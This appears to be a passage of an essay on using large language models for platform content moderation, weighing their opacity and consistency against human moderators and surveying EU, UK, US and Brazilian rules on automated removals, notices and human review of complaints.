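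Facebook's policy on hate speech moved from standards towards detailed rules, at least until 2025. Keydar and colleagues argue that LLMs enforce it more like a standard, by responding to many features of a post and its context at once. They call the result "rules by the millions", a vast number of tiny rules that the model has learned and people cannot easily inspect. A user who reads the published policy may still be unable to predict a decision, and a regulator who approves the policy has not checked how the model applies it.

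In the tests with written policies, some models flagged insults that the rules allowed, which supports part of this argument. But other models often change their decisions when the policy changes, so the gap differs between models.

Chakrabarti and Willner point out that large platforms already deny discretion to frontline reviewers, which is one reply to both critiques. Replacing a contractor who must follow a checklist with a model removes little deliberation, because policy staff do most of it. This reply is much weaker for volunteer communities, where the same people write and apply the rules.

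Human decisions are inconsistent too. *The Gray Area* (2026) studies disagreement between Reddit moderators. On r/changemyview, moderators left up comments nearly identical to others they had removed. But unlike an LLM, a moderator can discuss a disputed post with colleagues and take responsibility for the result.

LLMs could also improve deliberation. Willner compares current policy-making to "designing airplanes without a wind tunnel", because a platform learns how a rule works only after months of retraining classifiers or people. With an LLM, a football forum could test a draft ban on insulting referees against last month's posts. If the model flagged 300 posts, members could read a sample and decide whether they wanted those removed. The test would show how the model applies the rule, which may differ from how moderators would apply it, so moderators should label some of the posts themselves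 before seeing the model's answers.

### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) allows a platform to remove a post without human involvement, but requires it to disclose the automation and to involve people if the user complains.

| DSA provision | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| Article 14(1) | Describe its moderation in its terms, including algorithmic decisions and human review |
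| Article 15(1)(e) | Report each year on its use of automation, including its purposes, indicators of accuracy, possible error rate and safeguards |
| Article 16(6) | Tell people who report illegal content if it uses automation to handle or decide their reports |
| Article 17 | Give users specific reasons for a restriction, and say whether it used automation to find the content or make the decision |
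| Article 20(6) | Have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints, and not decide them "solely on the basis of automated means" |
| Article 42(2) | If it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, report twice a year and give accuracy indicators for each official EU language |

Small companies are exempt from some of these duties, including the one on complaints, unless they run a very large platform. Since early 2026, platforms have published their transparency reports using a common EU template, which should make the reports easier to compare.

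Wisniak suggests that LLMs could help platforms write the notices that Article 17 requires. An LLM can produce a fluent explanation for every removal, but it may invent the reason, as models did in Meta's experiments. A platform that relies on such explanations could send users millions of specific notices that don't give the actual reasons for its decisions.

Under Article 20(6), an LLM could summarise a complaint and suggest an answer as long as qualified staff supervise the decision. The article does not set a minimum time for human review. An employee who approves 1,000 suggestions in an eight-hour day has less than 29 seconds for each.

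Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a narrower group of decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Removing one joke would rarely qualify, but closing an account that somebody needs for work might. In July 2024 a court in Amsterdam found that X had made such a decision when its software restricted the visibility of an account that Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, used professionally.

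Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the user can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making the contract exception easier to use by specifying that a decision can qualify even if a person could have made it.

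### Deadlines, detection duties and human review

Other laws push platforms towards automation. Under Article 6 of the DSA, a platform can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and does not act quickly. The EU's regulation on terrorist content gives platforms one hour to comply with a removal order. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms, within 48 hours of a valid request, to remove intimate images published without consent.

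None of these deadlines requires a platform to let software decide, but a company that receives thousands of reports a day needs some way to sort them. Penalties for slow removal also make missed violations more expensive, which lowers the threshold at which automatic removal makes financial sense. However, Article 8 of the EU's DSA prohibits governments from imposing a general duty on platforms to monitor everything users post.

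Britain goes further in encouraging automated detection. Section 10 of the Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to take proportionate measures to prevent users from encountering the most serious kinds of illegal content, and to minimise how long it stays up. In its codes of practice, the regulator Ofcom recommends that many services use hash-matching to find known images of child sexual abuse. Services can use other methods, but following the codes is the safest way to show compliance. Under section 121, Ofcom can order a service to use accredited technology against terrorist content or child sexual abuse.

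The Act also protects users against mistakes. Section 22 requires services to consider freedom of expression and privacy, and section 21 requires a complaints procedure that covers some misuse of automated detection. Unlike the DSA, the Act does not specifically prohibit a service from deciding those complaints by software alone.

Brazil's Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that platforms have a duty of care, and added obligations on transparency and due process, as Beatriz Kira and Ivar Hartmann explain in the Journal of Online Trust and Safety (2026). Previously, with few exceptions, a platform was liable only if it disobeyed a court order to remove specific content. The duty of care gives platforms a reason to look for harmful content before anyone complains, and the due process obligations discourage them from removing too much.

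In February 2026 Britain relaxed its own data-protection rule on automated decisions. Companies can now make a wider range of significant decisions by software alone, if they tell the people affected, let them respond and offer human intervention. Stricter limits still apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as a person's religion or sexual orientation, which posts often reveal. Under the new rule, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. A platform whose reviewers approve whatever its LLM suggests may therefore still be making solely automated decisions in law.
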